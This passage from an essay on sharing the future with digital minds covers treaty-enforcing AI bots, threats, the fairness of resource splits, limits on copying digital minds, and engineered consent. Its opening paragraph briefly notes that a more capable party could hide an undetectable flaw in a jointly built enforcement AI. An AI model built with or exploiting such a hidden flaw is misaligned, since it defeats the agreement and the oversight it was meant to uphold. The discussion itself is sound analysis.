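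Another of their ideas is the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two rivals could build one together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other can't find. It would be safer for the less capable side to design the bot and the more capable side to inspect it. That works only if the less capable side, presumably the humans, can build a good enough enforcer.

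Forethought is more hopeful that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but worries about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, and a law against them might be unstable or unacceptable to some people. Moorhouse doesn't expect international treaties about space to hold either. None of these proposals has a track record, so any probability of keeping the share is a guess.

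### Whether the agreement would still be fair

An agreement to split resources can benefit both sides when they make it and still look indefensible later. If a digital mind needed 20 watts, 0.01% of the Sun's output could support 200 billion such minds for each of ten billion humans. A utilitarian who welcomed the split as insurance against getting nothing would, after winning, have a strong reason to break the agreement, because even a tiny share could support so many lives.

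A utilitarian who agreed to the split is in much the same position as someone who buys fire insurance and can't demand a refund when the house doesn't burn down. The digital minds are in a different position, because others would have made the agreement on their behalf before most of them existed.

Ordinary norms of equality would also undermine the split. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every mind received the same basic income and digital minds kept multiplying, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. Preventing this would require either favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status or restricting copying. They find restrictions easier to defend, because people would accept similar ones for themselves. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would surely limit births or require parents to show they could support their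 children.

For the remaining privilege, they compare humans to minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison with the elderly is the weakest, since most people expect to grow old and so benefit from the same rule. The rhinos are a closer match, but societies give up far less than 200 billion lives to protect each animal.

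Designers could also create digital minds that approve of the arrangement. Many people would object to engineering children to hold convenient opinions, but *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* suggests that digital minds may differ in two ways. Their designers probably can't avoid shaping their preferences, and may be able to give them preferences that don't conflict with one another, whereas an engineered child might suffer from such conflicts. These points support choosing agreeable preferences over hostile ones. They do less to show that the resulting consent makes the split fair, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that engineered consent can't reliably protect a digital mind's interests.
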